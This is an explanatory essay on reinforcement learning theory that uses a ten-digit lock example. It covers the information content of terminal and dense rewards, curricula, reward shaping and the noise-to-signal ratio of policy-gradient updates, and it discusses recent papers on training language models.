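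Their method in effect weights each prompt by $1/p$. For the one-digit agent, this would turn the average gain of $\alpha q^2$ back into $\alpha q$, the rate of supervised learning. In practice, a group with no successes has no gradient to multiply by $1/p$, so they also change the number of attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives hard prompts more weight. In its tests on mazes and school maths, the model solved a larger share of its training tasks at least once when trained with this method than with GRPO.

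In competitive games, an agent trained by self-play wins about half its games at every level of skill, because its opponent is a copy of itself that improves along with it. Each result therefore carries close to a full bit of information. Patel thinks this helps explain the success of programs such as AlphaGo. A maths problem doesn't get harder as the model improves, so developers have to adjust the difficulty themselves.

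Starting from a better model raises the pass rate on every prompt. Patel argues that a model can hardly learn from reinforcement learning without a reasonable initial pass rate, which is why the training often seems only to bring out abilities that the pre-trained model already had. Letting the model think for longer also raises the pass rate, but uses more tokens. If 100 times as many tokens raise the pass rate from 20% to 80%, the reward carries 0.72 bits both before and after, so the number of bits per token falls by a factor of 100.

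### When does a curriculum help?

A curriculum starts the agent on easier tasks and makes them harder as it improves. For example, a locksmith could build versions of the ten-digit lock that check only the first digit, then the first two, and so on. An agent that remembers its results has a 50% chance of success on its first attempt at each stage and learns one digit from each attempt, so it finds the code in ten attempts, compared with an average of 512.5 for the full lock. The curriculum works because the locksmith already knows the code and reveals it through the easier locks.

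Patel says that curricula are often essential for reinforcement learning but not especially helpful in pre-training, and he attributes this to the pass rate. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) works out a simple case mathematically. An agent picks one number per episode, which should be close to a target. In the dense version, the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the target, while in the sparse version, the reward is close to zero unless the number is near the target.

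With dense rewards, learning time grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance, and a curriculum makes little difference. With sparse rewards, in the simplest version of the task, the time is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{e^{d^2/2}}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the starting distance divided by the effective width of the target, which depends on both the target's size and the randomness of the agent's choices. Moving the start from four widths away to six multiplies the time by about 10,000. Vastola and colleagues average out all the sampling noise, so this delay comes entirely from the tiny average update, as it did for the one-digit agent.

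They found that curricula also help when actions take effort. The agent may have two locally best strategies, one near the target and one close to doing nothing, which they call quitting. An agent that starts out doing almost nothing can get stuck there. A good curriculum begins with a target so wide, or choices so random, that there is only one locally best strategy, then narrows the target or reduces the randomness once the agent has moved far enough. If it does this too soon, the agent still quits.

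This model has only one action per episode, a linear policy and no critic, and Vastola and colleagues expect that adding a critic would reduce some of the difficulties. In richer settings, the benefits of automatic curricula vary. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) tested such curricula on 256 goals in the game Craftax. Some agents only learned a little faster, while others kept a larger advantage to the end of training, depending on how their learning carried over between tasks.

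Curricula can also help without reinforcement learning. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), models learned to find the next step of a proof by looking many steps ahead. Models that began with shorter searches reached greater depths than models trained without a curriculum, so low pass rates can't be the only reason task order matters.

### Training on problems the model almost never solves

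A pass rate near one half gives the most information per episode, but problems with the lowest pass rates may matter more for learning new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes this point with a calculation. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, and that is its true pass rate, it is practically certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable but adds almost nothing to the range of problems it can solve with many attempts. Only problems with no success in the sample can extend that range, and with a group baseline they provide no gradient.

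Ordinary training achieves little on such problems. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) selected problems that a model had failed 64 times out of 64 and found that GRPO brought little or no improvement. Qu and colleagues used a stricter test of 128 failures, and ordinary training eventually produced some successes on about 6% of the problems. Rewarding the model for more varied token choices made its responses increasingly random without solving more problems.

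They also tried mixing in easier problems. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but then levelled off below what it reached when trained on the hard problems alone. They attribute this to *ray interference*, in which the updates favour problems that already produce rewards, and improving on those can hold back progress on the others. In a test with only two problems, a closely related easy problem helped slightly, while an unrelated one of similar difficulty slowed learning badly. The easier tasks in a curriculum therefore need to teach something the hard ones require.

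Their own method, POPE, gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution and asks it to continue. They use the shortest opening that lets the model succeed at least once, and train on equal numbers of problems with and without this help. They never train the model to reproduce the human text. In the lock example, giving the agent the first three digits would raise its pass rate from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 128, but would also give it three bits of information that did not come from any reward. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes an older, related method, R³, which starts the model near the end of a worked solution and gradually moves the starting point toward the beginning.

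POPE raised the model's success rate on single attempts at recent competition problems from 48% to as much as 58%. What the model learned with help also carried over to attempts at the hard training problems without help. Qu and colleagues think it carried over because the model often goes back over the opening it was given, and so practises steps it could reach alone. When they told the model not to repeat or refer to the opening, it did better on problems with help but worse on problems without it.

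Other recent methods add information from outside the reward or try to learn more from failures. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses many attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds a few worked solutions from a teacher, and then returns to reinforcement learning. *Cog-DRIFT* rewrites hard problems in forms the model can sometimes solve. *LatentRevise* (2026) tries to recover a training signal from the failed attempts in groups where no response passed.

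## When does a denser reward teach more?

A reward at every step can teach an agent more than a single reward at the end, but only to the extent that the agent could not have predicted it. The proof for terminal rewards needs little change to show this. Let $r_1, \dots, r_T$ be the rewards at the $T$ steps of an episode and $a_1, \dots, a_T$ the actions. The score vectors still contain no information about the reward function $F$ beyond the history $h$, so the update carries at most the joint entropy of the rewards, given the actions:

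$$I(G;F\mid h)\le H(r_1,\dots,r_T\mid a_1,\dots,a_T,h)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(r_t\mid r_1,\dots,r_{t-1},a_1,\dots,a_T,h)$$

The sum counts each reward only for what the earlier ones left uncertain. If all $T$ rewards are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the limit is $T$ bits. (If the agent can respond to rewards during the episode, the same sum applies, with each reward conditioned only on the actions up to its own step.)

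The limit takes the actions as given because an agent's uncertainty about a reward can come merely from not having acted yet. Suppose an agent already knows the lock's code but still picks every digit at random. Before it acts, each reward is as uncertain as a coin toss. Once it has picked a digit, it knows what the reward will be, so the reward teaches it nothing.

The dense version of the lock reaches the limit. On the first attempt, each of the ten rewards is equally likely to be 1 or 0 whatever digits the agent tries, and the rewards are independent. The first attempt therefore provides 10 bits, about 900 times the average for the terminal version. This is the code's entire entropy, so the agent then has nothing left to learn.

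Other ways of rewarding the same ten digits fall in between. The table is for an agent that remembers every result and never wastes an attempt.

| Reward | Bits from the first attempt | Attempts needed to open the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail at the end | 0.011 | 512.5 on average |
| Pass or fail at the end, plus 1 at every step | 0.011 | 512.5 on average |
| 1 for each right digit until the first mistake, then 0 | 2.0 | 6 on average |
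| Number of right digits, given at the end | 2.7 | 11 at most |
| 1 or 0 for each digit separately | 10 | 2 on average |

In the third row, the agent gets ten rewards but only 2 bits of information, because everything after the first mistake is predictable. Marks for each step of a proof may behave the same way if one wrong line invalidates all the lines that follow. In the fourth row, the reward comes only at the end of the episode but has eleven possible values. The agent can find the code by changing one digit at a time and checking whether the total rises or falls, though a better strategy would need fewer attempts.

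### Information sparsity

The second row of the table adapts an example from *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon, 2021). In any task with a reward at the goal and zero everywhere else, adding the same positive constant to every reward gives the agent a nonzero reward at every step, but doesn't change the best policy or make it easier to find. Rewarding the agent according to its distance from the goal also removes the zeros, but this helps the agent learn because the reward now depends on where it goes.

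Arumugam and colleagues conclude that what makes credit assignment hard is a lack of information, which they call *information sparsity*. Let $S$ be a state, $A$ the action the agent takes there and $Z$ the return from that step onward. They measure

$$I(A;Z\mid S)=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(p(Z\mid S,A)\,\|\,p(Z\mid S)\big)\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how much knowing the action shifts the probabilities of the possible returns. A task is $\varepsilon$-information-sparse if this information is at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy the agent might start with. As with the one-digit agent, adding a constant to each reward does not change the information.

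Added up over the lock's ten digits, the information is 0.011 bits for the terminal version and 2.7 bits for the dense version. The dense total is less than 10 bits because $Z$ is a sum, so an agent that learns that six of the remaining digits were right does not learn which six. Arumugam and colleagues also consider the whole sequence of returns, one from each step onward, which reveals the individual rewards by subtraction. The information between the episode and this sequence equals the sum of the entropies of the rewards, each conditioned on the returns that come after it. For the dense lock, this is the full 10 bits.

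The example with the constant works only if episodes have a fixed length. If reaching the goal ends the episode, a bonus of 1 per step encourages the agent to stay away from the goal, and a penalty of 1 per step encourages it to hurry. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) discusses a 1993 result by Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons about agents that estimate the return of each action and start with all their estimates at zero. The time such an agent needs can grow exponentially with the number of states if the only reward is at the goal, but with a penalty of 1 per step it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

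The penalty also improves exploration, independently of the information in the reward. When the agent tries an action, its estimate of that action's value drops below zero. Untried actions then look better, so the agent explores systematically instead of wandering. Sowerby and colleagues found the same advantage in a corridor of 60 states.

### Does this information predict how hard a task is?

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, tested a related measure on standard tasks. *Policy information capacity* is the mutual information between a policy's parameters $\Theta$ and the return $R$ of an episode:

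$$I(R;\Theta)=H(R)-H(R\mid\Theta)$$

The capacity is high if different policies earn different returns and each policy earns roughly the same return every time. If each policy always enters one fixed code on the lock, and all codes are equally likely, the capacity is again 0.011 bits for the terminal version and 2.7 bits for the dense one.

This measure counts an agent's ability to do badly as much as its ability to do well. A second version, policy-optimal information capacity, therefore replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable. The probability of "yes" is $\exp((R-R_{\max})/\eta)$, which is 1 when the return $R$ equals the best possible return $R_{\max}$ and falls as the return gets worse. The constant $\eta$ sets how quickly the probability falls, and Furuta and colleagues chose the value that maximized the information.

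They estimated both measures without training any agents. They took 56 policy network designs, gave each one 1,000 random settings of its parameters, and ran every setting for 1,000 episodes. They did this on 12 control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated figure walk. They measured how hard each task was by averaging the scores of many learning algorithms on it.

The second measure had a correlation of 0.81 with the average score. The correlation was only 0.37 for the variance of the returns and −0.35 for their entropy, so varied returns are a poor guide to the average score unless the variation depends on the policy. The original measure was less correlated with the average score than the second, but it better predicted the success of random search. With only twelve tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.81 correlation is wide, from about 0.43 to 0.94.

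Furuta and colleagues also compared rewards instead of tasks. They wrote 16 reward functions for two tasks in which an agent has to reach a target. Most of the functions depended smoothly on the distance to the target, and the rest were sparse. Both measures correlated with how well PPO did after 500,000 training steps, so a designer could use them to discard bad reward functions with little compute.

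Both measures describe policies near the start of training, and Furuta and colleagues warn that they may be largely uninformative about later stages. The measures also show only how easily an agent can increase its reward, not whether that reward represents what the designer wants.

### Shaping a reward without changing the goal

Adding rewards can change which policy is best. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a method that avoids this, *potential-based shaping*. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. The agent then receives

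$$r'_t=r_t+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

An agent gains potential when it moves towards the goal and loses the same amount when it moves back, so it gains nothing overall by going back and forth. Over a whole episode, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving $\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1)$. If every episode starts in the same state and the potential is zero at the end, every return changes by the same constant, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

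*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a task almost the same as the lock, in which an agent goes down a binary tree, choosing left or right at each level, to reach one particular leaf. In terms of the lock, the potential is 1 if all the digits so far are right and 0 otherwise, except that it is always 0 at the start and the end. The agent then earns +1 for a correct first digit and −1 for its first mistake after that. If it makes no mistake, the reward of 1 for opening the lock cancels the drop in potential at the end, so the last step earns 0. Every attempt has the same return as in the terminal version, but the rewards now show where the first mistake was, which raises the information from 0.011 bits to 2.

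Those bits come from the designer, who has to know the code to write this potential. A potential unrelated to the code would give equally dense rewards. If the potential were the number of 1s the agent has picked, the agent would get a reward for every 1 and lose all of these rewards at the end. The best policy would still be to open the lock, but the extra rewards would depend only on the agent's choices, so they would provide no information about the code. In a real task, the designer usually has partial knowledge, such as a map that shows distances but not obstacles.

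Whether the agent benefits from the extra information depends on how it learns. Dann and colleagues study *epsilon-greedy* agents, which estimate the return for each action in each state. They usually take the action with the highest estimate but pick one at random with probability $\varepsilon$. Suppose all the estimates start at zero. With the shaped reward, each mistake earns −1, which lowers that action's estimate below the other's. The agent therefore corrects its mistakes one after another, and the number of episodes it needs is proportional to $T/\varepsilon$. With the unshaped reward, no estimate changes until the agent happens to reach the right leaf, which takes exponentially many episodes.

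If the estimates start at −1 instead, the advantage of shaping disappears. A mistake earns −1, which matches its estimate, so the estimate doesn't change. The right actions have the same estimate, so the agent doesn't favor them. On a ten-digit lock, it would need about 512 episodes to get the last nine digits right by chance. The rewards contain the same information in both cases, but only the agent with optimistic estimates uses it.

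### Finding a first success

Several theorems show that a suitable dense reward can save an agent from an exponentially long search. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, state one for a simplified model of reasoning. The model is a tree with $T$ steps and few correct paths, and the agent learns by standard policy optimisation. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they compare the expected number of samples needed to learn a nearly optimal policy:

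$$\text{terminal reward: at least } \frac{2^T}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{prefix reward: at most } T$$

The prefix reward gives a failed attempt some credit for the steps before its first mistake. Like the curriculum of easier locks, this lets the agent get the steps right one at a time. In the lock table, it reduces the number of attempts from 512.5 to 6.

The saving depends on locating the first mistake in each failed attempt and on correct paths being rare when the agent starts learning. For language models, another model usually locates the mistake, and it can be wrong too. An agent that already chooses the right step 99% of the time completes ten steps correctly in 90% of its attempts, so it finds successes without help. But over 1,000 steps, the same agent would succeed only about once in 23,000 attempts.

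Dann and colleagues prove a more general result for epsilon-greedy agents. For a current policy $\pi$, they look for a better policy $\pi'$ and define the *myopic exploration gap*

$$\alpha=\max_{\pi',\,c}\ \frac{V^{\pi'}-V^{\pi}}{\sqrt{c}}$$

where $V^{\pi}$ is the average return of a policy and $c$ says how thinly the agent's exploration covers what the two policies do. In a task with few enough states to list, $c$ has to be large enough that neither policy takes any action in any state more than $c$ times as often as the exploring agent does. The gap is large if a noticeably better policy is close to the current one.

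The theorem bounds the number of episodes in which the agent uses a policy with a gap of at least $\alpha$ to at most about $T^2d/\alpha^2$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the agent's estimates. The bound holds if the agent's class of functions can represent the true returns and every intermediate estimate the algorithm tries to fit. A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on $1/\alpha^2$ is unavoidable for this way of exploring.

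In the tree with ten choices, an agent whose preferred action is wrong at every level reaches the right leaf with probability $(\varepsilon/2)^{10}$. If it always acts at random, so that $\varepsilon=1$, the probability is 1 in 1,024. At the more typical value of $\varepsilon=0.1$, it falls to about 1 in 10 trillion, because the agent keeps repeating its wrong choices. The inverse of this probability is $1/\alpha^2$.

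A small reward for every right action along the correct path reduces $1/\alpha^2$ to about 2,400, because the agent can now do better by changing a single action, even when the goal is far away. Less frequent rewards also help. Dann and colleagues describe a grid with breadcrumb rewards every $B$ steps along the shortest route. The agent has to find at most $B$ correct moves by chance before it earns another reward, so the exponent in the bound falls from the episode length to the distance between breadcrumbs.

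Potential-based shaping does not change the gap in tasks with few enough states to list, because the gap depends only on returns and shaping leaves the differences between returns unchanged. Dann and colleagues therefore attribute the practical success of shaping to optimistic starting estimates, as in the tree.

### Dense rewards that mislead

In another version of the grid, the breadcrumbs lead into a corner far from the goal. The goal still has the highest reward, and the best policy still goes straight there, but an epsilon-greedy agent learns to follow the breadcrumbs. It then needs exponentially many episodes to find the goal, as it would without them.

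A dense reward can mislead an agent like this even if it contains all the information about the task. Suppose the lock gives a reward of 0.01 for every wrong digit and 1 for opening. Opening it is still by far the best result, since an attempt with ten wrong digits gets only 0.1. The first attempt also reveals the whole code, because a digit that gets 0.01 must be wrong. But a policy-gradient agent learns to pick wrong digits. At the start, the average push towards a wrong digit is about five times as strong as the push towards the right one, because the agent so rarely opens the lock. As it learns to pick wrong digits more often, it opens the lock even less.

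The entropy of the rewards therefore limits what an agent could learn but does not show whether a particular method will make the agent better or worse. Information sparsity and policy information capacity partly share this weakness, since a misleading reward can also depend strongly on the agent's actions. Policy-optimal information capacity is less affected, because it depends on whether policies differ in how close they come to the best possible return.

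Reward functions that make the same policy optimal can differ greatly in how fast an agent learns from them. Sowerby and colleagues generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. Among the 5,000 that made the intended route optimal, the number of correct choices the agent made in 10,000 steps of learning varied widely.

Sowerby and colleagues then tried rewarding intermediate goals in the corridor with 60 states. Giving every intermediate goal the same reward made the agent learn more slowly than having no intermediate goals. Rewards that increased towards the end made it learn faster. The researchers explain the difference by how far ahead an agent has to look before the right action becomes clearly better than the alternatives. With equal rewards it has to look further, because reaching the next intermediate goal brings no more reward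 than reaching the previous one.

### Working out what a total means

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors polynomial in the length of the episode. This result seems to conflict with the exponential lower bounds, which suggest that an agent with only a terminal reward is at a severe disadvantage on long tasks.

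An agent may have to learn from a fixed set of $n$ recorded episodes, without collecting more. Each record contains the states, the actions and one number, the sum of the step rewards. One method looks for a function that assigns a reward to each state and action so that the sums over each episode match the recorded totals as closely as possible. The agent can then use this function to fill in the missing step rewards and run any algorithm that needs them.

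For a policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its true average return and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the return according to the fitted rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and the true one must be among them. The *coverage* coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often the recorded data contain that action in that state. If good behaviour is common in the data, $C$ is small.

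When many episodes pass through the same state, errors in the fitted rewards before and after it cannot keep cancelling in the totals unless the error on each side is nearly the same in every episode. For example, suppose a courier passes through the same depot every day at noon and reports only the day's earnings. If someone credits a morning route with £5 too much and an afternoon route with £5 too little, the total will be right for a day that combines the two, but wrong for a day that combines the same morning route with a correctly credited afternoon route. The errors cancel on every day only if they add the same amount to every morning route and subtract it from every afternoon route, which doesn't affect which routes are best. The proof uses the same reasoning.

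The fourth row of the lock table fits these conditions. If the agent learns only the number of right digits, each digit contributes to the total independently, so the state only needs to record the position in the code. Each possible digit appears at each position in half of random attempts, which gives $C=2$. The complete right code appears in only one of 1,024 random attempts on average, so earlier theorems that relied on the coverage of whole episodes would have given a much worse guarantee.

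Older work on rewards given once per episode relies on similar structure, including *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Yonathan Efroni, Nadav Merlis and Shie Mannor, 2021) and *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Niladri Chatterji and colleagues, 2021). This work assumes well-behaved reward functions, mostly linear ones, in which the total reward is a weighted sum of known features of the episode. In the linear case, each episode gives one equation in the unknown weights, and enough varied episodes determine all the weights, even though no single episode shows which step was responsible.

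Jia and colleagues also consider an agent that can return to the middle of an episode and try new continuations. They prove that the advantage of each action, under any policy, can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best. This is potential-based shaping with the value function as the potential. Using the expected return after each action, without subtracting the value of the state, can lead to a worse policy. The agent needs extra episodes to estimate these step rewards, whereas a designer with a map could supply them at once.

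### Why the theorems do not conflict

The exponential lower bounds are on the number of episodes an agent needs to find a success. Jia and colleagues instead start from data that already contain good behaviour and ask how hard it is to identify the good actions. If the data contain no good behaviour, $C$ is huge and their guarantee is useless. On the lock with a pass-or-fail reward, the value of the last digit depends on the nine before it, so the state has to include all of them and $C$ is 1,024.

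The same happens with a language model whose actions are single tokens. Jia and colleagues point out that its state contains the whole response so far, so covering every state and action is essentially the same as covering every complete response. Their bound then has no advantage over earlier ones.

For a language model, coverage is closely related to the pass rate. Suppose a model passes with probability $p$, and a second policy produces only the model's correct responses, in the same relative proportions. The second policy produces each correct response $1/p$ times as often as the model does, so $C=1/p$. At a pass rate of one half, $C$ is 2, no matter how many tokens the responses contain. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, it is 100,000. A long response is therefore hard to cover when success is rare, not because of its length alone.

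"No harder up to polynomial factors" still allows large differences. The bound on the number of episodes grows with $T^3$, which is 1,000 for ten steps and a trillion for 10,000 tokens. This is an upper limit, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether better proofs can remove such factors, but the theorem does not rule out a real difference of this size. When the pass rate is near one half, binary step rewards carry at most $T$ times as many bits as a terminal reward. A factor of $T$ is polynomial, so for 10,000 tokens a dense reward could supply 10,000 times as much information per episode without contradicting the theorem.

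### Exploring with only a total

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has to find good behaviour and interpret its results at the same time. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to this case. In place of the coverage of a given dataset, they use *coverability*, which is the best coverage that any single dataset could give of all the policies the agent might choose. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best return, their algorithm needs about

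$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,T^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $d$ measures the complexity of the functions it uses. A comparable algorithm with step rewards needs fewer by roughly a factor of $T$.

The result requires that these functions can represent the true rewards and returns, as well as the intermediate estimates. The algorithm explores optimistically, acting on an explanation that predicts a high return from among those that fit its results reasonably well. Chen and colleagues show that the algorithm has to fit the step rewards and the returns together. An agent that fits the rewards before deciding where to explore can get stuck in a region where it never collects the data that would correct its mistake. The joint optimisation takes too much computation for most practical purposes, but Chen and colleagues give a simpler version for environments in which actions have no random effects,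 as when a language model appends tokens to a text.

They also prove that outcome rewards can be exponentially worse than step rewards even when an episode has only two steps. In their example, the agent knows how its actions change the state, and the rewards depend on $d$ unknown numbers through a simple formula. With step rewards, about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough. If the agent sees only the sum of the two rewards, the number of episodes any algorithm needs grows exponentially with $d$. The coverability bound still holds, but here it must allow for an enormous range of possible actions.

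The lock shows how adding two rewards can destroy this much information. Suppose the agent enters all ten digits in one step and earns 0.05 for each right digit. In the second step, it earns 0.05 for each wrong digit, or 0.5 if the lock opened. An agent that sees the two rewards separately learns how many digits were right and can find the code in at most 11 attempts. The sum is 0.5 for every wrong code and 1 for the right one, so an agent that sees only the sum again needs 512.5 attempts on average.

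## What does a policy gradient lose when it adds rewards together?

Adding dense rewards together before an update can discard most of their information, and it usually makes the update noisier. On the first attempt at the dense lock, the ten separate rewards provide 10 bits, but their sum provides only 2.7. An agent can keep all the information and still make a noisy update, so the information loss and the noise need separate calculations.

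### Three updates from the same rewards

Let $s_t$ be the score vector of the action at step $t$, $R$ the return of the episode and $G_t$ the reward-to-go from step $t$. Leaving out the step size, a policy gradient can use the rewards in three ways:

$$\text{episode-level: } (R-b)\sum_t s_t \qquad \text{reward-to-go: } \sum_t (G_t-b_t)\,s_t \qquad \text{per-step: } \sum_t A_t\,s_t$$

The episode-level update gives every action the same advantage. If an experienced baker marks each step and the total is good, this update reinforces every step, including the careless kneading. The reward-to-go update credits each action only with the rewards from that step onward. The per-step update uses a separate advantage $A_t$ for each action. On the lock, $A_t$ can be the digit's own reward minus a baseline, because each digit affects only its own reward.

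An advantage based only on an action's own reward fails when the action affects later rewards. A line of a proof may earn nothing itself but make the next three lines possible, and this advantage would give it no credit for them. For such tasks, a per-step advantage has to include an estimate of the action's effect on later rewards, which usually comes from a critic.

Replacing the return with the reward-to-go is safer because both updates have the correct average, as *PAGE-PG* (2022) notes. Papers often call the reward-to-go version GPOMDP and keep the name REINFORCE for the version that uses the whole episode's return. *Stochastic Recursive Momentum for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) writes the same GPOMDP sum in a different order, multiplying each reward by the score vectors of all the actions up to that step.

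With a terminal reward, the update is the same whether one treats the whole response as one action or each token as a separate action. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, concludes that the choice doesn't matter for most language-model training. Rewards for individual tokens would change this, but Jang says that laboratories score whole responses because they have no good way to score single tokens. Many of the things laboratories care about, such as whether a program passes its tests, are also properties of the finished response.

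### How much information does the sum keep?

According to Qi Lu's summary in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (2025), Yingru Li claims in *Information Bandwidth in Reinforcement Learning* that an update with one scalar advantage per episode carries at most $\log_2 B$ bits, however large the model. Separate advantages for each step raise the limit to $H(r)$, the entropy of the rewards.

In the proof by Thinking Machines, $B$ is the number of values the advantage can take, and with that definition the limit of $\log_2 B$ bits per episode is correct. The summary instead defines $B$ as the batch size, which cannot be right. With a batch of one episode, the limit would be $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, yet the one-digit agent can learn one bit from a pass-or-fail episode. With a batch of 1,024, each episode could supply 10 bits from a reward with only two possible values.

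The other limit is correct if $r$ stands for the whole sequence of rewards and the entropy is conditioned on the actions. Separate advantages do not create information, however. If the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, $H(r)$ is at most one bit, and dividing that reward among the steps cannot raise that entropy.

The dense lock shows how much a sum can lose. A random attempt gets exactly $k$ digits right with probability $\binom{10}{k}/1024$. An agent that learns only the total then knows that the code is one of the $\binom{10}{k}$ codes that differ from its attempt in $10-k$ places. On average, the total provides

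$$10-\sum_{k=0}^{10}\frac{\binom{10}{k}}{1024}\log_2\binom{10}{k}\approx 2.7 \text{ bits}$$

A total of 10 reveals the whole code, but the most common total, 5, leaves 252 possibilities. The total has eleven possible values, so the $\log_2 B$ limit is 3.5 bits. The true figure is lower, about 2.7 bits, because totals near 5 are much more likely than the others. The remaining 7.3 of the code's 10 bits would identify which digits were right.

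The loss grows quickly with the length of the episode. For $T$ independent rewards that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the entropy of the sum is about $\tfrac12\log_2(\pi e T/2)$ bits. Over 10,000 steps, the separate rewards provide 10,000 bits, while their sum provides about 7.7.

Adding rewards together loses information only when different sequences of rewards have the same total. Suppose the lock gives a reward of 1 for a right first digit, 2 for the second, 4 for the third and so on up to 512 for the tenth. Every combination of right and wrong digits then has a different total, so a single number between 0 and 1,023 is enough to determine the whole code.

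Rewards-to-go lose nothing at all, because neighbouring values differ by exactly one reward:

$$G_t-G_{t+1}=r_t$$

If an agent's rewards-to-go begin 6, 5, 5, the first digit was right and the second was wrong. The agent could recover all 10 bits by subtraction, but a policy gradient just multiplies each reward-to-go by a score vector and moves the parameters by the result. The update for a digit therefore also depends on the rewards that came after it.

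### Signal and noise on the lock

We can see how much the other rewards disturb the update for one digit by multiplying out the episode-level update. This gives 100 products, one for each pairing of a digit's score with a digit's reward. At the start, each score is +1/2 or −1/2. Subtracting a baseline of 5 from the total reward is the same as subtracting 1/2 from each digit's reward, so each centred reward is also +1/2 or −1/2.

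Ten of the products multiply a digit's score by its own reward. Each of these always pushes the digit by 1/4 in the right direction, since it reinforces a right choice and discourages a wrong one. The other 90 products multiply a digit's score by another digit's reward. Each of these is equally likely to push the digit by 1/4 in either direction, so it has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/16.

Each digit gets one useful product and nine random ones. Its average update is 1/4, which is a third of the standard deviation, $\sqrt{9/16}=3/4$. On any one attempt, the update moves the digit the right way half the time and the wrong way about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the products cancel and the digit doesn't move.

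With the terminal reward and no baseline, every success pushes each digit by 1/2 in the right direction, so the earlier formula for rare successes applies, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times the mean. At $p=1/1024$, that factor is $\sqrt{1023}$, or about 32.

The reward-to-go update removes the 45 random products in which the reward came before the digit. The first digit's ratio is still 1/3, because the other nine rewards all come after it. The ninth digit has one random product left, which gives a ratio of 1, and the tenth has none. If each digit uses only its own centred reward, all 90 random products disappear and every update is exactly 1/4 in the right direction.

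*Non-uniform Noise-to-signal Ratio In The REINFORCE Policy-gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) combines these quantities into one ratio, the variance of the update divided by the squared length of its mean. This ratio equals the number of episodes an agent has to average before the standard deviation shrinks to the size of the mean. The table gives the ratio for all ten digits together at the start of training.

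| Reward and update | Bits in what the update uses | Noise-to-signal ratio without a baseline | Noise-to-signal ratio with a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 0.011 | 1,023 | 1,022 |
| Dense rewards, episode-level | 2.7 | 109 | 9 |
| Dense rewards, reward-to-go | 10 | 43 | 4.5 |
| Dense rewards, each digit's own | 10 | 1 | 0 |

For dense rewards with a baseline, each figure is the number of random products divided by the number of useful ones, so 90 random and 10 useful products give 9, and 45 and 10 give 4.5. Without a baseline, the average return of 5 also multiplies every score, which pushes each digit an extra 2.5 in a random direction.

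The number of bits in a reward is a poor guide to the noise in the update, as the version with doubling rewards shows. Its total contains the whole code, but mixes the signal for the digit worth 1 with rewards of up to 512. Even with a baseline, the mean of that digit's episode-level update is only 1/591 of the standard deviation. This ratio is far worse than with the terminal reward, although the total contains about 900 times as much information.

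As the agent gets better, the terminal reward can start to give a less noisy update than the sum of the ten dense rewards. Suppose the agent picks each digit correctly with probability $q$. Each score and each reward has a variance of $q(1-q)$, and the average update for a digit is also $q(1-q)$. Each random product therefore has a variance equal to the square of the average update, so the nine of them contribute 9 to the noise-to-signal ratio whatever the value of $q$. The ratio for the terminal reward is $(1-p)/p$, which falls as the pass rate $p$ rises and drops below 9 once the agent opens the lock in more than one attempt out of ten. The terminal reward reinforces digits only when all ten are correct, while a high total also reinforces the few digits that were wrong.

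### How noise grows with the length of an episode

On the lock with dense rewards and a baseline, the noise-to-signal ratio is $T-1$ for the episode-level update and $(T-1)/2$ for the reward-to-go update. It is zero at any length if each digit's update uses only that digit's reward. With the terminal reward and no baseline, the ratio is $2^T-1$, which grows exponentially because the pass rate falls as the lock gets longer. If the pass rate stayed at one half, the ratio would be 1 at every length, because every digit affects the reward.

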